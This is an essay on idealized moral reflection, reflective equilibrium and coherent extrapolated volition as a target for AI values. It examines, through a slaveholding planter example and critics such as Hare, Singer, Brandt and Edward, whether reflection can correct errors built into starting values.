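# Idealized moral reflection and the flawed values it starts from

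## Idealized reflection and its dependence on starting values

Idealized moral reflection means working out what a person, or a whole society, would value with more knowledge, more time, clearer thinking and better company. Some philosophers use it to explain what words like "right" and "good" mean, and some AI researchers have proposed it as a way to choose goals for very capable AI systems. It appeals to both groups because nobody has to write down the correct values beforehand. But reflection has to start from the moral judgments, desires and concerns that people already have, and some of these starting values may be badly wrong.

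Suppose a conscientious planter in 1800 owns forty people. He keeps his word, worries about whether he is doing right, and is embarrassed by bad arguments. If he had unlimited time to think, every fact, and flawless logic, would he become an abolitionist?

Whether idealized reflection would turn a slaveholder against slavery depends on what his acceptance of it rests on. Perhaps he believes that it is wrong to force labour out of a person who can run his own life, but that the people he owns cannot run theirs. The second belief is a factual error. Once he corrects it, his own principle commits him to abolition without any new values. But perhaps he holds, as a basic value, that only people of his own kind have any claim to liberty. No fact about the abilities of the enslaved contradicts that. He can learn exactly what a mother goes through when he sells her children, agree that it is dreadful,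 and conclude, without any error of logic, that he ought to manage his estate more gently.

Most real people would probably fall somewhere between. A planter might have a general view about who deserves liberty that he has never examined, and feel a twinge each time he separates a family. Where he ends up then depends on how much weight the reflection gives to the twinge and on whether he will give up views he is very sure of, and time, facts and logic do not settle either question.

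### Why specify a procedure instead of values

Anyone deciding what a powerful AI system should aim at faces a similar problem. The direct approach is to choose the values now and write them in. *Indirect normativity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, means specifying a procedure that people or the machine then follow to find the right values. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry gives as the typical example an AI that aims at whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

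The argument for this approach starts from the moral errors of past societies. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine Archimedes building a long-lasting artificial mind that ran on a fixed version of ancient Greek morality. The Greeks thought slavery acceptable, so the machine would have kept treating it as acceptable for as long as it lasted. It would be strange if the present generation were the first to make no such mistake. If present values do contain errors, writing those values into a machine makes the errors permanent.

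Archimedes needed a way to pick out improvements to the machine's values without knowing in advance what they were. Random drift would not have helped, since most random changes to a moral code are nonsense, and no one today would have wanted him to build a grander version of whatever his own city admired. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes counting as improvements the changes of mind that come from learning new facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better. The planter and an abolitionist could both accept this proposal, each expecting the procedure to prove him right.

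### Reflective equilibrium and extrapolated volition

Nelson Goodman proposed the method of *reflective equilibrium* in 1954, originally for logic, and John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971 (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025, *Reflective equilibrium*). A person starts from judgments she already holds and looks for principles that would account for them. Where the two clash, she revises one or the other until they fit. For example, someone considering the principle that lying is always wrong might judge that a particular lie would be all right, and she could revise either the principle or the judgment (Knight 2017, *Reflective Equilibrium*). The equilibrium is narrow if she does little more than tidy up her initial judgments. It is wide if she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and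 in this version any judgment may be revised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, and Rawls recommended the wide version.

Rawls admitted only considered judgments, which a person makes when she knows enough, is calm, and stands neither to gain nor to lose by the answer. The planter fails the last test because abolition would ruin him, so a strict follower of Rawls would exclude his judgment about slavery from the start. But his neighbour, who owns nobody, is well informed, and has no money in the matter, has thought slavery natural since childhood, and her judgment passes. A person can meet all of Rawls's conditions and still be grossly mistaken, and confident about it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry acknowledges. Rawls also let people discard judgments they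 make with hesitation, which in the planter's case would remove the twinge and keep his approval of slavery.

*Extrapolated volition* is Yudkowsky's idea that what is right, for a given person, is what that person would want with all the facts, all the arguments, and complete self-knowledge and self-control. It starts from what people want. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so the helper brings lemonade because the friend would have asked for it if he had known. The theory applies the same reasoning to morality. Someone bent on revenge might drop it after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes might stop on seeing how much of his zeal was bitterness towards the people who wear them. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI extrapolate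 the wishes of all humanity and act where they agree.

### Starting point and order

Rawls accepted that his method might not have a single endpoint, even for one person. Her endpoint could depend on the judgments she starts with and on the course her reflection takes. These two kinds of path dependence work differently.

Suppose two brothers each promised their late father to keep his land. Both believe that promises to the dead still bind, and that an act is wrong only if it harms the living. These beliefs conflict here, because selling the land would harm nobody alive. One brother is surer about promises and the other is surer about harm. They hear the same arguments in the same order, and each gives up the belief he holds less firmly. One concludes that he must keep his share and the other that he may sell, and both now have consistent views. This is starting-point dependence, because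 the brothers differed only in how sure they were of each belief at the outset.

The order in which one person considers cases can change the conclusions she reaches. Suppose she starts with the principle that lying is always wrong, and settles clashes in a sensible enough way, by siding with whatever has more support at that moment. If the first case she considers is a lie that would hide a friend from a murderer, her principle has little support yet, so she amends it to allow lies that protect someone. From then on, she sees nothing wrong with a comforting lie to a dying man. If she considers the same cases but begins with fifty swindles and self-serving fibs, the strict principle fits every one of them, and her trust in it grows. She then overrules her sympathy for the dying man, and later concludes that she may not lie to the murderer either.

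An ideal reasoner with unlimited time could detect this second problem by rerunning the reflection in many shuffled orders and comparing the results. Rerunning would not solve the problem in the brothers' case, because every run starts from the same values. If the planter holds his view of who deserves liberty firmly enough, a thousand shuffled runs will all end on it, and he will take their agreement as confirmation.

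### Errors that leave nothing to notice

Reflection can uncover an ordinary moral error because the error conflicts with something the person already believes. A man who condemns cruelty but whips his horse will sooner or later notice the conflict if he thinks carefully. New facts can also produce a conflict. British law abandoned its double jeopardy principle, which barred courts from re-examining cases, after DNA testing arrived. The philosopher Manuel Cordes, in a paper that Brun and colleagues summarize, explains that once people knew about the tests, the principle conflicted with what they spontaneously thought right. The new fact mattered because people held a conviction that, given the tests, counted against the principle.

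A *moral blind spot* is an error that the people making it do not recognize and see no reason to re-examine. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that people today probably have some. Besides known but unsolved problems such as poverty, there may be others that people do not see as problems at all. Their paper gives two deliberately opposing examples. Later generations may regard compulsory schooling as child abuse, or they may think it abusive to let anyone leave school at eighteen.

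The planter with the bedrock view about his own kind is in this position. He believes that it is wrong to force labour out of an innocent person and wrong to break up a family. Neither belief conflicts with anything he does, because in his mind "person" and "family" cover only some people, so even flawless logic finds no contradiction. Reflection may even make matters worse, because each new case he considers fits his view and makes it feel better tested.

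Other blind spots are easier to correct. A slaveholding planter might sincerely believe that God made all souls equal but never have applied that belief to the people listed as property in his account books. Unlimited time and logic would correct his error. The hard cases are errors that are consistent with the rest of a person's beliefs and values. Much of the disagreement over idealized reflection is about how many real moral errors are of this kind, and the planter is badly placed to estimate how many of his own are.

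### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether to trust reflection often slide between these:

1. If the starting values contain an error, does the endpoint contain it too?
2. Do people who start with different values end up in the same place?
3. Could the person who has done the reflecting tell, from the inside, whether it went right?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. If the planter and an abolitionist both reflect perfectly and still disagree, at least one of them has presumably gone wrong, though the philosopher T. M. Scanlon allows that two conflicting equilibria might be equally justified. Their disagreement does not show which one has gone wrong, and agreement would not show that either is right.

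Everyone in a group can converge on the same error. Suppose views about slavery lie on a scale from 0 (wholly acceptable) to 1 (wholly wrong), and the truth is 1. A hundred planters start at various points between 0.1 and 0.3. They talk every evening, and after each talk every man moves halfway towards the group's average. After ten evenings, the gap between any two of them is about a thousandth of what it was. However many more evenings they talk, their views will stay between 0.1 and 0.3, because an average always falls within the range of the numbers averaged.

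Brun and colleagues describe a related result that Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter got from computer simulations. The simulated agents sort examples as acceptable or not, starting from labels that represent their intuitions. They adjust a rule as they go and share their verdicts with one another as precedents. The more densely the agents were connected, the more likely the group was to settle on a single rule. Because the labels represent only the agents' initial intuitions, this finding about agreement leaves open whether the rule is any good.

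Real reflection can do more than average the views people already hold. An argument can lead someone to a view that nobody in his circle held, as it does for the planter whose defence of slavery rested on a false belief about the abilities of enslaved people. But an argument needs a premise that the hearer accepts, and a hundred people with the same blind spot may all lack the premise that would correct it.

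Agreement is therefore more reassuring when people's errors are independent than when they come from the same source. Suppose ten people each have a 30 percent chance of being wrong about slavery. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3 to the tenth power, about six in a million. If all ten took their view from the same upbringing, so that they are right or wrong together, the chance is still 30 percent. The two situations look the same to the people involved, since in both they see ten thoughtful people who agree.

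A change in values after reflection is no easier to interpret than agreement with the starting values. Suppose Archimedes's machine, with no more moral expertise than its builder, arrived at something like present-day ethics. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how it could recognize this as progress, when it might equally be a sign that its values had drifted. The planter who becomes an abolitionist has the same difficulty. An argument persuaded him, but arguments have also persuaded people of terrible things. He would want a test for good changes of mind, and he would have to choose it using the values he has.

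## The view that extrapolation corrects its own starting errors

The planter has to choose his test for good changes of mind using the values he has now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) accepts that nobody can avoid this and tries to limit the damage. A person's present values pick only the first test. The person uses that test to improve, then picks a better one. If the first test was any good, errors in the starting values ought to shrink as this repeats. Yudkowsky wrote the paper as a plan for what a superintelligent AI should aim at, assuming engineers had already solved the harder problem of building one without wiping out humanity.

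His simplest example works like the case of the orange juice and the lemonade. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his decision is box A and his volition is box B. An AI with a detailed model of Fred's mind could treat harder questions the same way, by predicting what he would say if someone gave him the knowledge he lacks, had him think for a year, and let him grow up for fifty more years.

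### Four improvements

Under CEV, the AI predicts what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. Thinking faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking smarter, would correct mistakes of planning. Someone who means to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Knowledge and speed would also be enough to correct a planter who defends slavery because of a false belief or a bad argument. But a planter whose basic value is that only his own kind has any claim to liberty could keep that value however much he knew and however fast he thought.

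Extrapolating what people would want if they were more like who they wish to be can correct deeper errors, because it lets their hopes about their own character change the result. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalization and that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred will still hope to be free of hatred after he stops believing in celestial beings, and that a Fred with less hatred would be appalled at the plan. It therefore does not count the killing as something Fred wants.

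This works on Fred because he already condemns hatred. It helps the planter in the same way only if something in his idea of a better man bears on slavery. Extrapolating a hope to become more merciful might lead him to support emancipation, but if he hopes to become a firmer master, extrapolation will make him one.

Growing up farther together means that the AI predicts how people would change in one another's company, including through social pressures that make them nicer, rather than modeling each person as if he decided alone. The extrapolation base is everyone alive, so a planter in 1800 would grow up alongside the people he owned, and their wishes would count as his do. I suspect that most of CEV's power to correct the planter's error comes from this. But the correction comes from including people who do not share the error, and the planter's own values need not improve.

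### Why "no" needs less agreement than "yes"

Yudkowsky defines three quantities that the AI uses to judge how far to trust an extrapolated wish. *Spread* is unpredictability. The AI may be sure that someone will want a banana tomorrow, or may put the chance at only 30%. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is today. At short distance he would readily agree. At medium distance he would need a long education and a lot of argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance he would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

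Correcting a deep moral error usually requires extrapolating a person at least a medium distance, since a man who would give up his view of slavery as soon as someone explained the problem did not hold it very deeply. Yudkowsky does not think that people should extrapolate each other that far. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks a friend should let the matter drop, because people are bad at guessing one another's deeper wishes and too inclined to meddle. He thinks an AI calls for different precautions.

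As one precaution, Yudkowsky's proposed AI acts only where wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly share a wish, with little spread (unpredictability) or muddle (self-contradiction), and few strongly oppose it. He does not want a simple headcount, and a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Blocking something also takes less agreement than bringing it about, because wrongly ruling out one of a thousand possible futures leaves people 999 to choose from, while wrongly steering everyone into one closes off the rest. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

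The rule guards well against mistakes in the AI's predictions, but it can help or hurt when the starting values are mistaken, because the same policy can often be described as either a "yes" or a "no". An abolitionist would describe emancipation as a ban on owning people. A slaveholding planter would describe it as an order to remake the whole economy, and his own wish as a ban on confiscating property. Bostrom raises a related worry, that an ungenerous minority could block protection for beings outside the extrapolation base, such as animals or digital minds.

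Yudkowsky had doubts about the rule before he finished the paper. If every change needs broad agreement, so does correcting the programmers' initial mistakes, and too much inertia would protect their first draft. He decided that a side that won strongly enough should be able to rewrite the whole procedure without compromising with the losers. He kept the agreement rules as an optional part of the starting procedure, which could be included if they did not get in the way. This makes it easier to remove a bad starting rule, but it also helps a confident majority remove a good one.

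### Letting the procedure rewrite itself

Before the AI works out what Fred wants, it works out which of his desires he would want it to consider. In Bostrom's example, an alcoholic may want a drink but also want the AI to ignore that craving. The same idea applies to the whole procedure. The programmers build an *initial dynamic*, a procedure that runs and then replaces itself with whatever people's extrapolated wishes favour. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or nothing, in which case the AI shuts down.

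So the programmers' definition of "what humanity wants" only has to work well enough to determine which definition people would prefer. For the same reason, Yudkowsky rejects an AI that grants each individual's extrapolated wishes separately. Such an AI could not revise the rules for how individuals affect each other, so any error in those rules would last forever. A collective procedure, however, can later decide to hand everything over to individuals.

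Someone has to supply the first version of the standard, though. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nonsense word, "flongy". A flongier version of you can't settle what the word means, because nobody could identify that version without already knowing. The procedure can start from changes that are better understood, such as knowing more and thinking faster. It works out what you would mean by wisdom after those changes, then what that wiser self would mean by it, and so on until the answer stops changing. Arbital's companion entry on *normative extrapolated volition* also depends on a starting point, because it defines "right" by reference to the result of extrapolating our current way of making decisions. If the planter's idea of wisdom includes hearing out people who disagree with him, each successive version of him will have heard more of them, but if his idea is that everyone should know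 their place, each round may refine that instead.

A common objection is that most people are bad, so their extrapolated wishes will be bad too. Yudkowsky replies by asking what the objector is comparing them with. Anyone who recoils from an imagined bad future is judging it by some better standard, and he argues that the extrapolation would be guided by that standard. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people have no better standard at all, but it leaves open how many people have one and whether it would outweigh their worse values.

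### A judge with an off switch

The last safeguard against a bad result is a *Last Judge*, one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and decides only whether it should go ahead. Yudkowsky would let people stop the AI but not steer it. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing else. If they saw the details, they would want to adjust them.

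Yudkowsky is not sure that a Last Judge, someone who approves or rejects the outcome of extrapolation, is a good idea, because any much better future will contain something that horrifies the people asked to approve it. His example is an American of 1800 judging America in 2000. Even most abolitionists of the time would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a mistake if it led there. In Arbital's version of the problem, ancient Greeks who checked the output of their own CEV would be dismayed to find no glorious deaths in battle. But if they virtuously refused to look, they might miss a coding error that turned their world into paperclips.

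A judge who can veto the result is useful if the machine malfunctions. He cannot correct a blind spot he shares, and he may do harm, because he will veto the results that correct it. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries at a different definition, which gives them 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3) over the future. Arbital adds that if a project needed a dozen tries, the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

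### Advice for the al-Qaeda programmers

People occasionally asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote the AI. He answered that they would probably fail, as anyone else would, and tile the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. But he then imagined terrorists who are brilliant enough to solve the technical problems and careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They still want to reduce Israel and the United States to ash and subordinate women to men, but they also dread future Muslim scholars looking at their AI and screaming in horror.

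In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, one of the terrorists asks what advice they could give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence, so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam. Someone suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there, but he would never take that advice. The only advice he might accept is advice he would want them to follow too, which rules out anything that names a favoured doctrine or nation. Yudkowsky thinks the remaining advice is to distrust your present self, extrapolate the person you would become if you knew more and thought faster, and include the whole world in the extrapolation. The terrorists would accept this because they expect everyone to see the light of Islam in the end. Yudkowsky follows the same advice himself.

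I am impressed by how little self-knowledge the argument requires of the terrorists. They only have to admit that they might be wrong about something and notice that their enemy is in the same position. They don't have to suspect any particular belief, which matters because people don't suspect their own blind spots.

People's willingness to accept a procedure is not strong evidence that it finds the truth. Arbital compares coherent extrapolated volition to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron, one putting it at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's number, but both could accept an AI that works out the mass from evidence, with a preference for simple theories. Measurements of the electron will show that one of them is wrong. Whether anything in ethics can settle disagreements in this way is disputed, and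 Arbital describes it as unlikely that every human being is implicitly asking the same moral question.

The advice to "include the whole world" also doesn't specify who counts. The terrorists can accept it because they regard Americans as people who might convert. A planter who thinks the people he owns have no claim to a say could agree that everybody's wishes matter and still leave those people off his list of everybody. If he gave an abolitionist advice in the same abstract words, the abolitionist would make a different list.

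### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable definitions of volition may lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, or to roughly the same one. He does not much mind if there are several, provided each would be a nice place to live. That condition relies on a standard outside the procedure, and if the starting values are wrong, the judgment of which places are nice may be wrong too.

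Yudkowsky worries more that kind people may be outnumbered. If only 20% of people cared about being kind, even after extrapolation, ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting themselves into hell. But they might vote to let anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create innocent sentient beings and torture them, since such a rule would not hurt the majority. They might also vote to take away the minority's say, or to make sure that the minority grew up selfish. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility under CEV as he conceives it.

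He refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure to rule it out. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that the al-Qaeda programmers would sharply advise him against trying. He guesses that people's extrapolated wishes would include such rights anyway. If they did not, the programmers could still switch the AI off, and might then extrapolate from something else, such as an idealized generic human with a push towards altruism.

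Arbital proposes a more elaborate repair. The AI first works out everyone's CEV, then uses the CEV of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the AI repeats the extrapolation without those parts of people that would ignore everybody else's wishes if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' CEV rejects the second result too, the AI shuts down. This could save the 20% as long as the contributors belong to it, but in the planter's century the contributors might well have been planters.

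Arbital also suggests that bargaining could protect a minority that cares intensely about something, since its members could use all their influence on that one issue. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky describes a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in one version, which makes a random person dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery then gives the others a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −100, for an average of −0.01. They would do better to give up the entire future than to risk the lottery, so the 1% can demand all of it. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, perhaps including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

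### Would the slave owners have come round?

Bostrom begins his case for CEV with the moral errors of past ages. Medieval Europeans thought it respectable entertainment to watch a political prisoner tortured to death, and Parisians were still burning cats for fun in the sixteenth century. He adds a *principle of epistemic deference*, that we should defer to a superintelligence whenever we can because it will probably be right more often than we are on most topics.

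Deferring to a superintelligence helps with the starting errors only if the answer to the question it is asked does not depend on them. If a slaveholding planter asks whether enslaved people can run their own lives, it will correct him. But if he asks what he would want after ideal reflection, it will accurately describe where his values, including the bad ones, lead. Bostrom himself suspects that goodness may be rare in human nature, and that refining human values could produce something worthless or even toxic.

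Some proponents are more confident. In 2022 one argued that it should not matter who builds the AI, because good reflection leads to the same place whichever group starts it. A critic replied that there is no neutral way to extend human values to strange new situations, just as there is no neutral way to continue a journey past the station where several train lines split. People who agreed on every earlier stop were following different lines all along. A defender answered that people will mostly diverge on matters like ice cream flavours, which they can settle individually, and that he expected broad agreement on questions such as whether involuntary slavery is wrong.

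The boldest argument for that expectation is that if nineteenth-century slave owners would have remained racist after extrapolation, then either the facts justify racism or the owners' basic norms of reasoning were radically unlike ours. They might, for instance, not have cared whether their moral intuitions were consistent, or have given no weight to empathy. Neither alternative seems believable. On this view, slavery already violated the owners' own standards, which they had failed to apply. The argument also relies on how quickly racist ideas lost ground once societies turned against them, which would be surprising if no experience or argument could change the minds of people who held them.

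I think this is right about many slave owners, and it fits the poor quality of their arguments. But it leaves out the planter who reasons as we do, values consistency, and feels some empathy for the people he owns, yet ranks that empathy below loyalty to his own kind. The speed of the change is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the United States, slavery ended through a civil war, and a society's opinions can change quickly because children learn different ones, even if few of the old owners change their minds. One participant in the same debate did not expect extrapolated slave owners to endorse slavery, but said he would not be hugely surprised if they did, because such a procedure is only as good as its inputs.

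### What counts as a viable starting point

In *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* (2022), Alex Flint accepts the central idea that a powerful AI should follow the wisdom people would grow into, but he doubts that anyone knows how to start the process. He imagines a robot vacuum cleaner that has a map, a planner and the goal of a clean floor. If engineers give it a map of the whole Earth and a faster planner, it will start vacuuming the Earth without ever reconsidering whether clean floors are worth the effort. People sometimes do revise their goals when they see more of the world, but nobody has said exactly why they can and the vacuum cleaner can't. A planter whose values only get better organized as he learns is uncomfortably similar to the vacuum cleaner, because he never revises his basic goals either.

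The AI also needs a model of each person, and a crude one may leave out whatever in the person could have grown wiser. A table of which words tend to follow which in someone's tweets clearly leaves it out. A large language model trained on the same person might capture it, but no one knows how to check. Someone must then decide which psychological states to read off the improved model. CEV uses people's wishes. Dreams are psychological states too, but nobody would use them to run the world, and Flint wants a theory of why wishes are a good guide and dreams are not.

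In Flint's last example, the error comes from the surroundings. In an alternative history, the researchers who build CEV are sure that the planets govern human lives. They construct a simulated world for people to grow wise in, and adjust it until it shows the astrological effects they expect. A person who lives there for ages, reasoning perfectly from what she sees, will believe in astrology. Nothing was wrong with her starting values, but the builders' mistake corrupted the "knew more" part. They have little chance of catching it if they refuse to inspect the result for fear of meddling, and if they do inspect it, they will find nothing odd because they believe in astrology too.

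Flint objects to handing these choices to an earlier AI that follows instructions by working out what people mean by them. He argues that it would have no clear meaning to work from, because the people giving the instruction do not know what they mean by growing wiser. Another researcher replied that each added layer of indirection still makes some progress, because judging whether a machine has learned our values well is easier than writing the values down. A different commenter suggested looking for ways of changing people's values that those people would call good in the ordinary sense. Flint answered that anyone who hopes to do this with models of human values must decide what makes a viable starting point, what counts as a reasonable way to develop from it, and on what basis to settle either question.

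In the discussion under *Coherent extrapolated dreaming*, one participant said that becoming wiser very often means finding something in yourself that does not make sense and resolving it. Another asked whether there aren't usually at least two coherent ways to resolve it. The two brothers with their father's land faced such an inconsistency and resolved it differently.

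## The view that coherence preserves the errors it starts with

The two brothers each cleared up an inconsistency, but neither could tell from that whether he had given up the right belief. Critics of reflective equilibrium have raised a broader version of this problem since the 1970s, in an objection usually called *garbage in, garbage out*. Adjusting judgments and principles until they fit removes conflicts, so an error that conflicts with nothing else remains.

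### Inherited judgments

In reviews of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* in 1973 and 1974, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer argued that people's moral judgments typically come from prejudice, religious schooling and unexamined dogma, so a theory built to fit those judgments takes on their errors. Singer later supported this argument with evidence from neuroscience and evolutionary psychology. Beisbart and Brun explain in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024) that Hare also took Rawls to mean that considered judgments are facts that theories are tested against and cannot overturn. Singer objected to Rawls's comparison of moral theory with linguistics. A linguist can dismiss one speaker's judgment as a slip but cannot tell English speakers in general that they are wrong about English. If moral theory works the same way, it can correct people's lapses from their own moral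 code but not the code itself.

Rawls has a good answer to Hare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes him calling even firm convictions "provisional fixed points", and he allowed that reflection might radically change a person's sense of justice. Singer's complaint about linguistics is harder to answer, and Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, explains why. Language works as a tool for communicating only if most of its users know how to use it, so English could not have had German grammar all along without anyone noticing. A society's morality has no comparable protection against error, and a society can last for centuries while being wrong about slavery.

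Rawls could also say that he only wanted to describe people's moral sensibilities, and that an accurate account of the planter's code does that. McPherson argues in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* that this only postpones the problem, because people who do ethics want to know what is right. He compares Rawls's reply to that of an astrologer who dismisses evidence from astrophysics by saying that only astrology can judge astrology.

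Rawls guards against prejudice mainly by admitting only considered judgments, a filter that excludes judgments from people who stand to gain by them. A planter's neighbour who owns nobody passes the filter with her view that slavery is natural. A woman the planter owns judges that nobody may own her, but she stands to gain more than anyone from abolition. Applied strictly, the filter would keep the neighbour's error and throw out the enslaved woman's judgment.

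Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made this objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Their example is the judgment that no one should receive less consideration for being a person of colour. A person of colour has a strong interest in this being true, but she also has excellent reasons to believe it, and Kelly and McGrath think it would be a mistake for her to set it aside.

Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, replies that she does not need it. She can start from judgments in which she has less at stake. One example is that a university was wrong to fire Sally for her height, David for his weight and John-Peter for his tattoo, since none of these affected their work. He argues that any general principle that fits these cases will also condemn discrimination by skin colour.

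The result depends on who chooses the principle. The neighbour could agree about Sally, David and John-Peter, and explain all three cases by the principle that employers must not treat white people differently on irrelevant grounds. Her principle fits the cases as well as the general principle does, and the filter has removed the judgment that would count against it. Edward himself notes a worry that some groups have suffered so much prejudice that they need explicit rules, and he thinks Rawls's philosophy is poorly suited to taking that history into account.

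Another proposal is to relax the filter by dropping the requirement of confidence. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues for this because many hesitant judgments might together outweigh a firm one. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality but has little confidence in it. Excluding his weak judgments would remove the ones that might have changed his mind. Dropping the requirement would also let the planter's twinge count, though it would do nothing for a neighbour who never feels one.

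### Confidence and credibility

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral judgment shows how strongly she believes it, not how much it deserves belief. If none of her judgments deserves belief, making them support one another cannot fix that. He later wrote that the method seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

Suppose a juror starts with even odds that a defendant was at the scene, and ten witnesses who have never spoken to each other all report that he was. If each witness is right 60 percent of the time, their agreement raises the odds to about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power). If each is right half the time, the odds stay even. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the probability that he was there falls below 2 percent. The juror hears ten matching reports in all three cases, so he needs to know how reliable the witnesses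 are before he can conclude anything from their agreement.

Beisbart and Brun accept this point. Goodman had already said in 1952 that coherence can increase credibility but cannot create it. So they require some of the commitments that survive to the end to have credibility of their own, apart from how well they fit with the rest. They reject Brandt's further claim that the method confuses confidence with credibility. They argue that a normal person's sense of which beliefs are credible is right reasonably often, and that anyone who thinks people can have justified beliefs has to assume something similar.

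That seems fair as a claim about people's judgments in general, but a blind spot is an exception to the rule. The planter's neighbour may judge well about broken promises, neglected children and cheating at market. Those sound judgments make her moral outlook as a whole look trustworthy, including her view of slavery, which fits with them. She would need a reason to suspect that view in particular. Beisbart and Brun expect theories about the sources of belief to supply such reasons, for example by showing that a certain kind of judgment tends to come from upbringing. But her view of slavery and her view that she should keep her promises both came from upbringing, so that origin alone gives her no reason to suspect one more than the other.

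Some defenders of reflective equilibrium concede that it does not guarantee truth. *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* answers Brandt by arguing that it is still the only rational method. Beisbart and Brun hold that it aims to help people understand a subject through a theory, and that truth is only one of several things that matter for this. Either position may be a good defence of the method, but neither gives grounds to expect that reflection will remove the neighbour's error.

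### A monstrous judgment and a flawless reasoner

Kelly and McGrath do not object merely because the method can lead to false beliefs. A detective who reasons well from planted evidence will accuse the wrong man, and nobody would blame her reasoning. They object that someone could follow the method perfectly and arrive at a view that no reasonable person would hold. Edward (2022), in *Against evil reflective equilibrium*, illustrates this with a person who judges, in one crowded place after another, that she is morally required to kill a few random people there. With that case, the argument goes:

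1. The method accepts as a starting point any moral judgment that a person holds calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from it.
2. Someone could hold in this way the judgment that she must kill a few random people in any crowd.
3. She could then consider all the arguments, make everything she believes fit together, and still hold that judgment.
4. If following the method were enough to make a moral view reasonable, her view would be reasonable.
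5. Her view is not reasonable.
6. Therefore, following the method is not enough.

McPherson makes a similar complaint about how people revise their views. He imagines Joe, who notices a conflict between his judgments about capital punishment and responds by forming a new belief about the moral value of art. This seems reasonable to him on reflection. On Rawls's account, people revise their views in whatever way seems best to them on reflection, so the account permits Joe's response.

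Edward denies the third step, that the killer could make everything fit. If she uses the method, she presumably thinks that she ought to use it, and the method excludes judgments that people make while frightened. A rule requiring random killings would leave people too frightened to reflect properly, so it conflicts with using the method. Edward claims only that this will "hopefully" prevent evil equilibria, and asks in a footnote whether some evil principles for very peculiar situations might still be part of one.

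Edward's argument works against evils that frighten the people who are reflecting, but it does not rule out slavery, which is hardly an unusual case. Slavery terrified enslaved people, but the neighbour could still spend a quiet evening on moral philosophy. When nearly everyone whose judgment counts is calm about a practice, it does not stop them from using the method for as long as they like.

Some critics would change the first step so that the method accepts only judgments a person is justified in holding, which would exclude the killer's judgments from the start. The Stanford entry reports that most defenders of the method reject this change because it decides in advance what reflection is supposed to find out. McPherson worries that the change leaves the method nearly empty. Almost everyone agrees that people should start from reasonable judgments and revise them in reasonable ways,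 but they disagree about which judgments and revisions are reasonable. To exclude the neighbour's judgment, someone would already have to know that it is unjustified, and nobody she talks to knows this.

### Widening the equilibrium

The most common reply is also that the killer's judgment could not survive, because she should be seeking a wide equilibrium, which takes account of much more than her own opinions. Norman Daniels developed this version of Rawls's method.

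The gambler's fallacy shows how a background theory such as probability theory can help. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that some people firmly believe that a coin is due for tails after a run of heads, and would accept a rule saying so. Their judgments and rule fit together perfectly. But someone who also has good reason to accept probability theory faces a conflict between that theory and the fallacy, and Beisbart and Brun note that many people have given up the fallacy under this kind of pressure.

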